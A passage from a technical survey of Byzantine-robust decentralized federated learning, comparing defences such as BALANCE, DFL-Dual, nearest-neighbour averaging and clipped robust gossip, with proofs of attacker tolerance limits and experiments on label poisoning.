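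The procedure is more plausible offline. An operator who owns all the machines and has a clean test set could simulate attacks of different sizes and choose $\delta_{max}$ before deployment. The result would depend on how well the simulated attacks match real ones. Yang and Ghaderi did not test the procedure or report runs in which $\delta_{max}$ was set wrongly.

### BALANCE: a tolerance instead of a quota

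Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, avoid estimating the attackers' weight or number. (The first author, Minghong Fang, is not the Fang who worked on BRIDGE.) In their method, BALANCE, a node judges each neighbour separately. In round $t$, after the local training step, node $i$ accepts neighbour $j$'s model if

$$\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert \le \gamma \exp(-\kappa\,\lambda(t))\,\lVert x_i\rVert$$

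The constant $\gamma$, which is unrelated to the spectral gap, sets the tolerance as a fraction of the length of the node's own model. The function $\lambda(t)$ grows during training, and $\kappa$ sets how fast the tolerance shrinks as it does. The node then averages the accepted models and mixes the result with its own:

$$x_i^{t+1} = \alpha\, x_i + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j\in S_i} x_j$$

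Here $S_i$ is the set of accepted neighbours. If the node accepts no neighbours, the formula is undefined, and the natural choice is for the node to keep its own model.

By default, Minghong Fang and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.3$, $\kappa = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\lambda(t) = t/T$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds. The tolerance therefore falls from 30% of the model's length at the start to about 11% at the end. It shrinks because honest models approach one another as training converges, so a distance that was normal early on becomes suspicious later. At the start, this single test limits an accepted model to a difference of at most 30% in length and about 17 degrees in direction.

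In the running example, the tolerance is 0.15 at the start of training and 0.055 at the end. At the start, node $i$ rejects the crude attacker and accepts all four honest neighbours, which takes it to 0.505. When it faces the hidden attacker, it accepts the attacker's value but still keeps the honest 0.61, and ends at 0.495. With the same values at the end of training, the node would reject both attacks, but also the honest 0.40 and 0.61, and would end at 0.508.

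In RTC and UBAR, an attacker can get an honest neighbour removed by sending a model closer to the node's own. BALANCE's fixed tolerance prevents this because a node accepts or rejects each neighbour independently of the others. Even a majority of attackers cannot cause a node to reject honest models, though they can still reduce those models' influence on the average.

The tolerance has its own weakness, because it depends on the length of the model and not on how far apart honest models are. If every value in the example were 10 higher, the distances between nodes would stay the same, but the initial tolerance would grow from 0.15 to 3.15. An attacker could then send a value almost 30 times as far away as the farthest honest neighbour's.

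An attacker can exploit this without failing the test. At the start of training, it can send each node 0.7 times that node's own model, which is exactly at the limit. If two of ten accepted neighbours do this and the other eight agree with the node, the node's model shrinks by 3% per round. Without gradient steps, the model would lose half its length in about 23 rounds. Gradient steps would counteract this shrinkage by an amount that depends on the learning rate.

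### What the theorem for BALANCE covers

Minghong Fang and colleagues prove convergence for strongly convex and nonconvex losses. They assume that every node's gradient is, on average, the gradient of one common loss, which they acknowledge means IID data. They also assume that the loss is smooth, the gradient noise has a variance of at most $\sigma^2$, the honest subgraph is connected, and the lengths of the honest models and their gradients stay below limits $M$ and $G$, respectively.

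If the learning rate $\eta$ and the tolerance $\gamma$ are small enough, then in the nonconvex case every honest node $i$ satisfies

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla F(x_i^t)\rVert^2 \le \frac{2\,(F(x_i^0) - F(x^*))}{\eta T} + 4L\eta\sigma^2 + \frac{4\gamma G M(1-\alpha)}{\eta}$$

where $F$ is the common loss, $x^*$ a point where its gradient is zero, and $L$ a limit on how sharply it curves. The first term vanishes with more training. The second comes from gradient noise and the third from the neighbours. For strongly convex losses, the distance to the lowest loss shrinks exponentially, again down to a remainder with one part for noise and one for the neighbours. The authors conclude that attacks do not slow convergence, since the rates match those of training without attackers.

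In each round, a node takes its own gradient step, and averaging with the models it has accepted then moves its model by at most $(1-\alpha)\gamma M$. The proof treats all of this second movement as error, whether the accepted neighbours are honest or Byzantine, so it holds for any number of attackers and never uses the assumption that the honest nodes are connected.

It also means the theorem cannot show any benefit from cooperation. The bound is lowest at $\alpha = 1$, where a node ignores its neighbours and trains alone. With IID data, a node that trains alone converges, and the theorem in effect bounds how much its neighbours can worsen its result.

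With the default settings, even that bound is very weak. The assumptions already guarantee that the squared gradient is at most $G^2$. In the MNIST tests, the learning rate was 0.0003, so the third term is $2000\,GM$. This is smaller than $G^2$ only if $G$, the limit on the gradient's length, is more than 2,000 times $M$, the limit on the model's length. A much smaller tolerance would make the bound useful, but the nodes would then accept few of their neighbours.

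### How BALANCE did in tests

The case for BALANCE therefore rests on its experiments. Most used 20 nodes, four of them Byzantine, with ten neighbours each. The data were non-IID, and on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) 80% of a node's data came from one class. Minghong Fang and colleagues ran each experiment ten times and reported the highest test error among the honest nodes. They tested seven attacks, ranging from wrong labels and random vectors to an adaptive attack designed with knowledge of the rule.

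| Task | Plain averaging, no attack | BALANCE, no attack | BALANCE, worst of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Activity recognition from smartphones | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Smile detection in photographs (CelebA) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

A backdoor attack succeeded on at most 2% of the marked inputs. Each of the eight older rules in the comparison, including plain averaging, failed under at least one attack on MNIST. Krum and UBAR did best among these, failing only when attackers trained on images filled with random noise. BALANCE was also the only rule that held up when half the network was Byzantine.

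On MNIST, the worst node's error fell from 0.29 when every node trained alone to 0.10 with BALANCE, a benefit of cooperation that the theorem does not predict. The error stayed at or below 0.14 when each node held images of only three digits, and at or below 0.12 on a ring or when each node had a 20% chance of dropping out of any round. It was 0.10 under both the ALIE and dissensus attacks. Minghong Fang and colleagues report that BALANCE withstood their adaptive attack with 80% of the nodes Byzantine.

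They also tested a fixed tolerance. Its highest error was 0.14, compared with 0.11 for the shrinking tolerance, so shrinking helps a little but is not essential. Extreme settings matter more, because nodes accept attackers if $\gamma$ is too large and soon reject honest neighbours if $\kappa$ is too large. However, the same defaults worked on all the datasets.

The tests may have been easier because, by default, all nodes started from the same model and learned slowly. The convolutional network's 10% error on MNIST is no better than that of the linear classifiers in Wu and colleagues' tests, so the models may not have moved far from their common start. Honest models would then stay well within the tolerance. The adaptive attack adds a small perturbation to honest models, and the paper does not report how close the attack's messages came to the tolerance. The shrinking attack described above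 would be a harder test.

BALANCE's error was still at most 0.11 when the nodes started from different models, which is difficult to explain. Two independent random models of equal length and many parameters are almost at right angles, so the distance between them is about 1.4 times their length. With a tolerance of 0.3, every node should reject all its neighbours and end with an error near 0.29, as if it had trained alone. The starting models may have differed only slightly, but the paper does not specify how much.

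BALANCE also does not guarantee that the nodes end with the same model, although the consensus error was only 0.01 in its own MNIST tests. *Model-Consistent Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Federated Learning for Collaborative Missions* (2026), a later comparison, reports the average, worst and best accuracy over the nodes for BALANCE because their models differed. That comparison allowed at most one Byzantine neighbour in five, so it does not test the claims about Byzantine majorities.

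### DFL-Dual: comparing the data behind the models

*Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents DFL-Dual, which adds a distance between datasets to the distance between models. A node estimates each neighbour's gradient from the change in its model during local training, and constructs artificial data that would produce a similar gradient. It measures how much these artificial datasets differ, using the Wasserstein distance (the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another), and adds a multiple of the distance between the models. For each model, including its own, the node uses these combined distances to split the other models into two groups, and selects the group whose direction is closer to that of the node's own model. It scores each model by its total distance to the selected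 group, splits all the models into two groups by score, and averages the group whose direction is closer to that of the node's own model. In tests with ten nodes, usually six of them Byzantine, accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed between 48.8% and 50.0% under six attacks, compared with 50.0% for plain averaging without an attack. Without the distance between datasets, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under one backdoor attack fell from 84.8% to 14.7%. However, the method has no convergence theorem, and constructing artificial data for every neighbour in every round takes far more computation than measuring a distance.

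## How many attackers a network can tolerate (2023–2026)

Each defence so far came with its own theorem and its own limit on attackers. A very low limit may be due to the rule, the proof or the network itself. Lamport, Shostak and Pease had settled the limit for fully connected networks, where no method works unless more than two-thirds of the nodes are honest. For networks with missing links, Gaucher and colleagues still called the limit an open question in their breakdown analysis, which appeared as a preprint in 2024 and at a conference in 2025. They derived a bound that no rule can beat and measured how close existing rules come to it.

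### Nearest-neighbour averaging

Farhadkhani and colleagues introduced the nearest-neighbour averaging (NNA) rule in 2023 for fully connected networks. Each of the $n$ nodes drops the $b$ models farthest from its own and takes the plain average of the remaining $n-b$, including its own.

In the running example with $b = 1$, node $i$ averages five models. It ends at 0.508 under the crude attack, where it drops the attacker's 9.0, and at 0.468 under the hidden attack, where it drops an honest node's 0.61. IOS gave the same two results, although it measures distances from an average rather than from the node's own model.

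Farhadkhani and colleagues combine NNA with momentum and allow non-IID data. Their proof uses only two facts about a round of mixing. The consensus error shrinks to at most $\alpha$ times its previous value, and the squared shift of the honest mean is at most $\lambda$ times that previous value. If both hold, a long training run leaves an average squared gradient of order $C\zeta^2$, where

$$C = c_1 + \lambda + \lambda c_1, \qquad c_1 = \frac{\alpha(1+\alpha)}{(1-\alpha)^2}$$

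The training proof works for any rule with known values of $\alpha$ and $\lambda$. Farhadkhani and colleagues established these values for NNA only in networks where every pair of nodes has a link.

### Adding up differences

Gaucher and colleagues extend this approach to other networks with a framework called robust gossip, or F-RG. A node first computes the difference between its own model and each neighbour's. It then combines the differences with a function $F$ and moves by the result:

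$$x_i^{t+1} = x_i^t - s\, F\big((w_{ij},\ x_i^t - x_j^t)_{j}\big)$$

Here $s$ is the communication step size and $j$ runs over node $i$'s neighbours. If $F$ is the weighted sum, this is ordinary gossip averaging.

Using differences avoids the error that Wu and colleagues found when the best-connected node has the most influence. On a link between two honest nodes, one adds a difference and the other subtracts it, so the link doesn't change the network's mean, and only the errors of $F$ can shift it.

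To limit those errors, the framework requires $F$ to be a $(b, \rho)$-robust summation. Suppose a node receives vectors $z_j$ with weights $w_j$, and let $S$ be any subset that leaves out a total weight of at most $b$. Then $F$ must satisfy

$$\Big\lVert F - \sum_{j\in S} w_j z_j\Big\rVert^2 \le \rho\, b \sum_{j\in S} w_j \lVert z_j\rVert^2$$

In robust gossip, $S$ stands for the honest neighbours. The left side is the squared error compared with adding up only their differences. The right side grows with their squared distances from the node. Since the node does not know which neighbours are honest, the bound must hold for every possible $S$. A small $\rho$ means a small error. (It has nothing to do with UBAR's $\rho_i$ or Wu and colleagues' contraction constant.)

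In this framework $b$ is a weight. If every link has weight 1, as in the examples below, $b$ is the largest number of Byzantine neighbours that any honest node has.

When all honest neighbours have the same model as the node, the right side is zero, so the node must not move. A clipping rule with a fixed radius does not meet this requirement, because an attacker could push the node by up to the radius times the attacker's weight. The radius therefore has to shrink as the honest models approach one another.

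Two choices of $F$ lead back to known rules:

- The geometric trimmed sum (GTS) discards the longest differences up to a total weight of $b$ and adds up the rest. In a fully connected network with equal weights, this is NNA.
- A clipped sum shortens every difference longer than a threshold and then adds them all up. With He and colleagues' oracle radius as the threshold, this is ClippedGossip.

GTS also matches the removal step of RTC when the weights are equal and the allowance covers a whole number of neighbours.

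### The bound no rule can beat

The algebraic connectivity, $\mu_2$, is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the honest subgraph's Laplacian, the matrix that computes each node's weighted sum of differences from its neighbours. It measures how strongly the links pull together the parts of the network that are slowest to agree. It equals the number of honest nodes in a fully connected network with links of weight 1, but is only about 0.17 in the dumbbell of two ten-node cliques.

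Let $\mu_{max}$ be the largest eigenvalue. If $s$ is at most $1/\mu_{max}$ and $2\rho b \le \mu_2$, one round of robust gossip multiplies the average squared distance from the original honest mean by at most

$$1 - s\,(\mu_2 - 2\rho b)$$

Averaging among honest nodes reduces error in proportion to $\mu_2$, while attackers can add error in proportion to $2\rho b$. Communication is guaranteed to benefit the honest nodes if $2\rho b < \mu_2$.

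In the other direction, Gaucher and colleagues prove that if $2b \ge \mu_2$, no algorithm can guarantee to reduce this squared distance by any fixed proportion, however small, on every network with those values of $b$ and $\mu_2$.

The proof uses three cliques of $m$ nodes each. Every node also has $k$ neighbours in each of the other two cliques. One clique is Byzantine, and the honest nodes don't know which.

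Suppose clique 1 holds 0 and receives 0 from clique 2 and 1 from clique 3. If clique 3 is Byzantine, all honest nodes already agree on 0, so their error is zero and the algorithm must leave them at 0. If clique 2 is Byzantine instead, clique 1 receives the same messages, so it also stays at 0.

Suppose clique 1 holds 0, clique 2 holds 1, and clique 3 is Byzantine. The attackers send 0 to clique 1 and 1 to clique 2. Each honest clique sees one other clique that agrees with it and one that doesn't, so neither moves, and the honest nodes never get closer to each other, whatever algorithm they run.

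In this network $b = k$ and $\mu_2 = 2k$, so it is exactly at the limit. The attack works regardless of the size of the cliques. With $m = 1000$ and $k = 1$, it succeeds even though each honest node has 1,000 honest neighbours and only one Byzantine neighbour. A large honest majority among a node's neighbours does not protect the node if nearly all of that majority belongs to the same clique.

This argument resembles He and colleagues' two-world proof, in which a single attacker invents a third clique. Here the third clique really exists and the attackers make up a third of the network, but the proof gives an exact threshold instead of only an order of magnitude. For a fully connected network of $n$ nodes, $2b < \mu_2$ becomes $2b < n - b$, which is the classical requirement that fewer than one-third of the nodes be attackers.

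The result shows that no guarantee stated only in terms of $b$ and $\mu_2$ can cover networks with $2b \ge \mu_2$. Some of these networks may still be robust, and Gaucher and colleagues expect that other measures of a graph could show that some networks tolerate more attackers.

### What the constants mean for real networks

The value of $\rho$ determines how much of the possible tolerance can be proved for a rule. The table applies the condition $2\rho b < \mu_2$ to a fully connected network of 100 nodes and to two joined cliques of 13 honest nodes each. In the second network, every node has eight neighbours in the other clique, so $\mu_2 = 16$.

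| Rule | $\rho$ | Condition | Byzantine nodes among 100, fully connected | Byzantine neighbours per node, two cliques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped sum, oracle threshold | 1 | $2b < \mu_2$ | 33 | 7 |
| Clipped sum, practical threshold (CS+) | 2 | $4b < \mu_2$ | 19 | 3 |
| GTS, including NNA | 4 | $8b < \mu_2$ | 11 | 1 |
| ClippedGossip, oracle radius | 4 | $8b < \mu_2$ | 11 | 1 |

No rule can have a $\rho$ below 1. The oracle rule in the top row reaches this limit, so clipping itself does not prevent the other rules from reaching it. But setting the oracle's clipping threshold requires knowing which nodes are honest, and Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether a practical rule can reach 1. CS+ is the best practical rule in the table, and its guarantee covers a little over half as many attackers as the oracle's.

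These figures are far higher than those in earlier theorems. In a fully connected network with equal weights, He and colleagues' training theorem needed more than 10,000 nodes to tolerate one attacker. Wu and colleagues' condition for agreement translates into $8b\sqrt{N} \le \mu_2$ for $N$ honest nodes, which allows only one attacker among 100 even before adding the constant for IOS. Much of the apparent fragility of robust gossip therefore came from limitations in the earlier proofs.

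Some sparse networks get no guarantee of this kind, even with only one Byzantine neighbour per node. That guarantee requires $\mu_2$ to exceed 2 under any rule and 4 under CS+, but $\mu_2$ is about 0.1 for a ring of 20 honest nodes and about 0.4 for a ten-by-ten grid with opposite edges joined. The dumbbell also gets no guarantee. The theory allows missing links but still requires many links between any two large parts of the network.

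An operator can compute $\mu_2$ quickly, whereas nobody knows an efficient way to check BRIDGE's reduced-graph condition. However, the relevant $\mu_2$ is that of the honest subgraph, and the operator does not know which nodes will turn Byzantine. With links of weight 1, removing a node lowers $\mu_2$ by at most 1, so subtracting the assumed total number of attackers from the whole network's $\mu_2$ gives a safe, though often pessimistic, estimate of the honest subgraph's $\mu_2$.

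None of these conditions depends on the number of parameters, although that number made older methods for agreeing on vectors impractical for large models. Those methods had to keep the nodes' models inside the smallest convex region containing all the honest starting models, while robust gossip only has to reduce the average squared distance.

### How CS+ chooses its threshold

CS+ requires the value of $b$ but not the identities of the Byzantine neighbours. When links have weight 1, a node sets its clipping threshold to the $2b$-th largest of the distances to its neighbours, and pulls any neighbour farther away back to that distance. If the node has fewer than $2b$ neighbours, the threshold is 0 and the node ignores them all.

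The factor of two guarantees that enough honest neighbours are among those at or beyond the threshold. Call these neighbours the far group. It has a total weight of $2b$, at most $b$ of which is Byzantine, so between $b$ and $2b$ is honest. Two kinds of error can occur. Clipping shortens the differences of honest neighbours in the far group, and the attackers can add at most $b\tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold. Together they come to at most

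$$\sum_{\text{honest, far}} w_j\,(\lVert z_j\rVert - \tau) + b\tau \ \le \sum_{\text{honest, far}} w_j \lVert z_j\rVert$$

The $b\tau$ term cancels because the far honest neighbours have total weight at least $b$, so the sum on the left subtracts at least $b\tau$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the right side is at most the far honest weight times $\sum w_j\lVert z_j\rVert^2$ over all honest neighbours. The far honest weight is at most $2b$, which gives $\rho = 2$, but with the oracle threshold it is exactly $b$, which gives $\rho = 1$.

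Trimming does worse because each attacker can cause two errors. When an attacker escapes removal, the node removes an honest neighbour of the same weight instead, so it loses that neighbour's contribution and keeps the attacker's, which may be almost as large. Doubling the error quadruples its square, so GTS has $\rho = 4$.

The running example shows the same pattern. With $b = 1$, CS+ uses the second-largest distance:

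| Attack | Threshold | Result under CS+ | Result under GTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crude (9.0) | 0.11 | 0.525 | 0.507 |
| Hidden (0.41) | 0.10 | 0.490 | 0.473 |

GTS is better than CS+ when the attacker is the farthest neighbour, and worse otherwise. Whatever message it sends, the attacker can move the node at most 0.018 from the honest average under CS+, 0.026 under ClippedGossip with the oracle radius, and 0.037 under GTS. CS+ does better than ClippedGossip here because its threshold is smaller than the oracle radius.

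In a lemma, Yang and Ghaderi bounded RTC's error by the distance to the farthest honest neighbour, which seemed too weak to support their theorem. With the GTS value of $\rho = 4$, RTC's removal step alone satisfies the stronger bound they gave for ClippedGossip, which uses a weighted sum of squared distances. This makes their theorem more plausible.

Implementations of CS+ should use the plain weighted sum, because the paper's proof does not divide by the number of neighbours, although its definition of the clipped sum does. With links of weight 1, a safe step size depends on the eigenvalues of the whole network. With Metropolis–Hastings weights, a step size of 1/2 always works, so the nodes need only local information.

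Slow messages reduce the share of attackers a network is guaranteed to tolerate. If nodes wait for every neighbour, an attacker can halt training by sending nothing. Gaucher and colleagues let a node proceed once the missing messages have a total weight of at most $b$, and prove that this at most doubles $\rho$. In a fully connected network, the share of attackers that CS+ is guaranteed to tolerate then falls from just under one-fifth to just under one-ninth.

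### Agreement on what?

Staying below the limit guarantees that one round helps, but the result after many rounds may still be poor because the attackers can shift the honest mean a little each time. Let $q = 2\rho b/\mu_2$ be the share of the tolerance that the attackers use up, and let $\gamma = \mu_2/\mu_{max}$. With $s = 1/\mu_{max}$, each round multiplies the consensus error by at most $1 - \gamma(1-q)$, so the honest nodes still come to agree.

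For the two cliques of 13 nodes, $\gamma$ is about 0.64. With one Byzantine neighbour per node, CS+ is guaranteed to cut the squared distance from the original mean to at most 52% of its initial value in the first round. If the nodes continue until they agree, the squared distance of their common value from that mean can be at most about twice the initial consensus error. With three Byzantine neighbours, the most that CS+ provably tolerates here, this bound rises to almost 70 times the initial error. These are upper limits, and real attacks may do much less damage. But an attack can count as tolerated in this theory even if the honest nodes agree on a value farther from the original mean than their starting values were on average.

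The training guarantee has a similar cost. If the nodes run several rounds of gossip between gradient steps, the average squared gradient falls to a remainder of order

$$\frac{q\,\zeta^2}{\gamma(1-q)^2}$$

When all honest nodes have similar numbers of links and $q$ is not close to 1, this is of the same order as ClippedGossip's remainder. The number of rounds per gradient step grows roughly as $1/(\gamma(1-q))$, so the guarantee requires the most rounds on poorly connected networks.

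With only one round per gradient step, the bound keeps a term in $\zeta^2$ even without attackers, unless the network is fully connected. This is probably a weakness of the training proof borrowed from Farhadkhani and colleagues, since plain decentralized gradient descent without attackers has no such term.

### Splitting the network in two

To test the theory, Gaucher and colleagues used their spectral heterogeneity attack, which targets the disagreement that averaging removes most slowly. The attackers compute the Fiedler vector $e$, the eigenvector of the honest Laplacian that belongs to $\mu_2$. Its positive and negative entries typically divide the network where it has the fewest links. If $X$ is the matrix of honest models, with one row per node, the attackers push node $i$ in the direction

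$$a_i = \big[e\,e^{\top}X\big]_i$$

For two equal cliques, $e$ has one value throughout the first clique and its negative throughout the second. The attack therefore pushes every node directly away from the other clique's average. Dissensus instead pushes each node away from its own neighbours, so it partly creates differences within a clique, which the next round of averaging would remove anyway.

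The strength of an attack matters as much as its direction. In earlier tests of NNA, attackers chose their message relative to the average of all honest models. On a sparse network, that average may be far from a given node's model, in which case trimming removes the message and the defence looks perfect. In the new tests, attackers started from each target's own model and searched for the distance that caused the largest error under the rule in use.

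The main test used the two cliques of 13 honest nodes, with one to 11 Byzantine neighbours per node. The nodes trained a small convolutional network on moderately non-IID MNIST data for 300 rounds with momentum. The attacks were spectral heterogeneity, dissensus, ALIE and IPM, and the defences were CS+, GTS, IOS and a version of ClippedGossip.

The spectral heterogeneity attack disrupted GTS, IOS and ClippedGossip more than dissensus or ALIE did, while CS+ was highly resilient. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that their theory ranks the rules correctly and that NNA fails well before the best possible limit. They attribute their attack's strength to the easy learning task, which leaves the network's connectivity as the main obstacle.

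They ran two further sets of tests:

- In an averaging task without training, the two cliques started from vectors centred on opposite points, and the nodes gossiped for 100 rounds.
- In random networks of 20 honest nodes, the researchers varied the probability of a link from about 0.25 to 1 to see how connectivity affects each rule, both in averaging and on MNIST.

The averaging results come from six random seeds, but each training experiment used only one. Training loss and test accuracy did not always move together under the spectral heterogeneity and dissensus attacks, so an attack that raises the loss may do less harm to the model's predictions.

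ClippedGossip was again at a disadvantage because the tested version clips less than the original. It divides by $b$ inside the square root of the radius, while He and colleagues' adaptive formula does not. This does not affect the result for GTS.

Another test used CIFAR-10 on two cliques of eight honest nodes, where $\mu_2 = 12$. The paper gives the number of Byzantine neighbours as one in some places and three in another. The difference matters because the guarantees for CS+ and GTS on this network cover one attacker but not three.

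### The dual view: clipping the links

In *Byzantine-Robust Gossip*, a separate paper that appeared in a journal in 2026, Gaucher and colleagues arrive at clipping from another direction. They give every node its own model and require linked nodes to hold the same one:

$$\min \sum_i f_i(x_i) \quad \text{subject to } x_i = x_j \text{ on every link}$$

The dual form of this problem replaces the constraints with a Lagrange multiplier, a vector, for each link. In each round, the multiplier on a link changes in proportion to the difference between the models at its two ends. Each node computes a signed sum $y_i$ of the multipliers on its links and sets its model to the $x$ that minimizes $f_i(x) - y_i^{\top}x$.

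When the goal is only to average the nodes' starting vectors, each node's model is its starting vector plus what it has received over its links, and the method becomes gossip averaging. Clipping the difference between a node's model and its neighbour's then clips that link's part of the dual gradient, and using the same threshold everywhere gives ClippedGossip.

Analysing the network link by link suits the case where an attacker can send each neighbour something different. It also raises the question of whether all links should share one threshold, which node-by-node analyses had not addressed.

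With a global threshold, an honest link is clipped equally at both ends, so clipping never shifts the honest mean, though attackers still can. Gaucher and colleagues give a rule for setting the threshold under which the total squared error never increases, but the nodes may never agree. Suppose one honest node holds 1, all other honest nodes hold 0, and the attackers also send 0. If the attackers control more links than the first node has honest neighbours, a safe threshold must clip that node's links to zero, so its value stays at 1. A global threshold also requires coordination across the network, which the attackers could try to disrupt.

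Under the CS+ rule, which uses local thresholds, each node clips the $2b$ neighbours farthest from it, where $b$ is its number of Byzantine neighbours. The honest nodes provably reach agreement if $4b \le \gamma\mu_2$, though possibly on a shifted value. In a fully connected network, the limit is again one-fifth. For the two cliques of 13, this condition allows two Byzantine neighbours per node, while the breakdown analysis of the same rule allows three.

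In the averaging tests on 20 fully connected nodes, both kinds of clipping beat local trimming under the worst attack whenever there was more than one attacker. Local trimming is equivalent to NNA, so NNA also does worse than clipping here, even though Farhadkhani and colleagues designed it for fully connected networks. The global rule performed about equally under every attack, but it hindered the nodes even when the attackers did nothing. On a sparser grid-like network with two Byzantine neighbours per node, the global rule stopped communication.

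The convergence guarantees in the 2026 journal paper cover only average consensus, in which the nodes average fixed vectors and take no gradient steps. The general algorithm is defined for smooth, strongly convex losses and requires each node to solve a small optimization problem in every round. Solving it is easy for averaging but generally takes a lot of computation for other losses, and neural network losses are not strongly convex. The guarantee available for training comes from the breakdown analysis.

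### Robust gossip inside a server

A server can use these rules by simulating a network among the vectors it receives. In *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026), the server treats each machine's vector as a node in a fully connected network, runs one round of robust gossip, and passes the results to an ordinary aggregation rule. With GTS, the gossip round is nearest-neighbour mixing, the preprocessing step from *Fixing by Mixing*.

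They measure a server's rule by a coefficient $\nu$, which limits its squared error to $\nu$ times the variance of the honest vectors. After one simulated round with $b$ attackers among $n$ machines, the coefficient becomes

$$\frac{2\rho b}{n-b}\,(1+\nu)$$

With 10 attackers among 100 machines, preprocessing with CS+, the clipped version, improves the guarantee, but preprocessing with GTS weakens it. CS+ lowers the known coefficient for the trimmed mean from about 1.31 to 1.03 and the coefficient for the geometric median from 5.06 to 2.69. GTS raises them to 2.06 and 5.39, respectively.

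The same paper contains a rule with a better coefficient than any of these, $\nu = 2b/(n-3b)$, or 0.29 in this example. The rule is a version of the Huber estimator, a classical robust average. The server repeatedly clips all vectors around a shared estimate, each time using the $2b$-th largest distance as the threshold. CS+ uses the same threshold, but this rule applies it around one common point, which a decentralized network cannot maintain without a server.

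Conversely, any server rule with a known $\nu$ can serve as $F$ in robust gossip. In a fully connected network, the condition $2\rho b < \mu_2$ then becomes $\nu < 1/2$. By the published coefficients, the trimmed mean meets this condition with up to five attackers among 100 nodes. The median and the geometric median have coefficients of at least 4 and never meet it, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that neither can guarantee agreement.

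## Poisoned labels, random neighbours and encrypted models (2025–2026)

The limits for fixed graphs assume an attacker who may send anything, neighbours who never change, and nodes that can read every model they receive. Papers from 2025 and 2026 each drop one of these assumptions. This considerably changes which rules work, and in one case using no defence works best.

### When only the labels are false

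*Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who follow the protocol but train on false labels. For example, on a social network that trains a content filter, some users might mark harmful posts as safe while their app computes and sends models correctly. Such a poisoned node is much weaker than a Byzantine one because it sends all its neighbours the same model and passes on what it has learned from honest nodes.

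False labels also limit how far a poisoned node's gradient can be from the honest nodes' average gradient at the same model. For a linear classifier, the largest such distance, $A$, is bounded, whereas a Byzantine node can make the distance as large as it likes. Let $\zeta$ be the largest distance for any honest node. When nodes hold very different data, $A$ and $\zeta$ are of the same order. The gradient of a node that labels its images of 3 as 6 is then hardly farther from the average than that of an honest node that holds only images of 6.

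The undefended rule in the paper is gossip averaging with doubly stochastic weights. The mean over all nodes, poisoned ones included, therefore moves along the average of all gradients. If a share $\delta$ of the nodes is poisoned, that average is at most $\delta A$ away from the honest one. Training settles where the overall average is zero, so the squared honest gradient is at most of order

$$\delta^2 A^2$$

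Suppose ten nodes have losses $\frac{1}{2}(x - z_i)^2$, the nine honest values of $z_i$ average 0, and the poisoned node's value is 5. With shrinking gradient steps, the nodes settle at 0.5. The graph affects how fast they converge but not the limit.

This depends on the weights. In a fan graph, nine honest nodes form a line and the poisoned node is linked to each. Equal-weight averaging would give the poisoned node 10/44 (about 23%) of the lasting influence, while Metropolis–Hastings weights give it 10%.

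For robust rules, Peng and colleagues prove an error of order

$$\left(\frac{\rho^2}{(1-\lambda-4\rho)^2} + \beta^2\right)\zeta^2$$

Here $\rho$ is Wu and colleagues' contraction constant and $\beta$ measures how unevenly the rule weights honest nodes. The number $\lambda$ is 0 for a fully connected honest network with equal weights and grows as the network becomes sparser, the reverse of Wu and colleagues' $\lambda$. The theorem requires $\lambda + 4\rho < 1$, and none of the robust rules they analyse meets this condition on the fan.

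### Why filtering is costly when data differ

An example with four honest and four poisoned nodes shows that a better proof could not remove this error entirely. The honest nodes are all linked to one another, and each also has two poisoned neighbours. Each of the two labels, 1 and 2, leads to a different model after a gradient step.

In one case, all honest nodes have label 1 and all poisoned nodes have label 2. Each honest node combines four models trained on label 1, including its own, and two trained on label 2. Since the honest nodes agree, a good rule returns the label 1 model. In the other case, two honest nodes have label 2 and everyone else has label 1. Each honest node again combines four label 1 models and two label 2 models, so the rule again returns the label 1 model, but this time it ignores half of the honest nodes.

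A rule that filters out a minority also filters out honest nodes with rare data. This can still be worthwhile against Byzantine nodes, which could otherwise do unlimited damage. A poisoned node can do only limited damage, and when the data is diverse, that damage is about as large as the loss from ignoring an honest node.

Peng and colleagues derive from the example a lower bound of order $\delta_{max}^2\min(A^2, \zeta^2)$, where $\delta_{max}$ is the largest share of poisoned models among those that any honest node combines. IOS reaches this order when the honest network is well connected and $\delta_{max}$ is small. If $A$ and $\zeta$ are similar, the undefended average has a better guarantee than IOS when $\delta < \delta_{max}$, that is, when poisoned nodes are rarer in the whole network than around the worst-placed honest node.

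The comparison leaves out constants. With the constants from the proofs included, plain averaging is guaranteed to do better in the worst case only if $\delta_{max}$ is more than about 5.7 times $\delta$. The lower bound applies only to rules that treat a node's own model like any other. BRIDGE and the original IOS always keep the node's own model, and ClippedGossip measures every distance from it, so the proof as it stands doesn't cover these three methods.

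### Tests with flipped labels

The main tests used ten nodes, one of them poisoned. The poisoned node reversed the order of the labels, so on MNIST a 0 became a 9 and a 1 became an 8. The nodes trained a linear classifier on MNIST and a larger network, ResNet18, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. In the most extreme split, each node held one MNIST digit or ten CIFAR-100 classes, and no two nodes shared a class.

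| Graph | Feature | IID data | Most extreme split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-castle | $\delta = 1/10$, $\delta_{max} = 1/9$ | all rules do well | plain averaging among the best |
| Line | the poisoned node separates honest nodes | all rules do well | plain averaging best; trimmed mean, IOS and others drop sharply |
| Fan | sparse honest subgraph, $\delta_{max} = 1/3$ | robust rules such as IOS beat plain averaging | plain averaging best; trimmed mean, IOS and others drop sharply |

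The most striking case is a line network. No rule can connect two groups of honest nodes through a Byzantine node, but a poisoned node in the same place still averages and forwards models, so its neighbours split the network in two if they discard its models.

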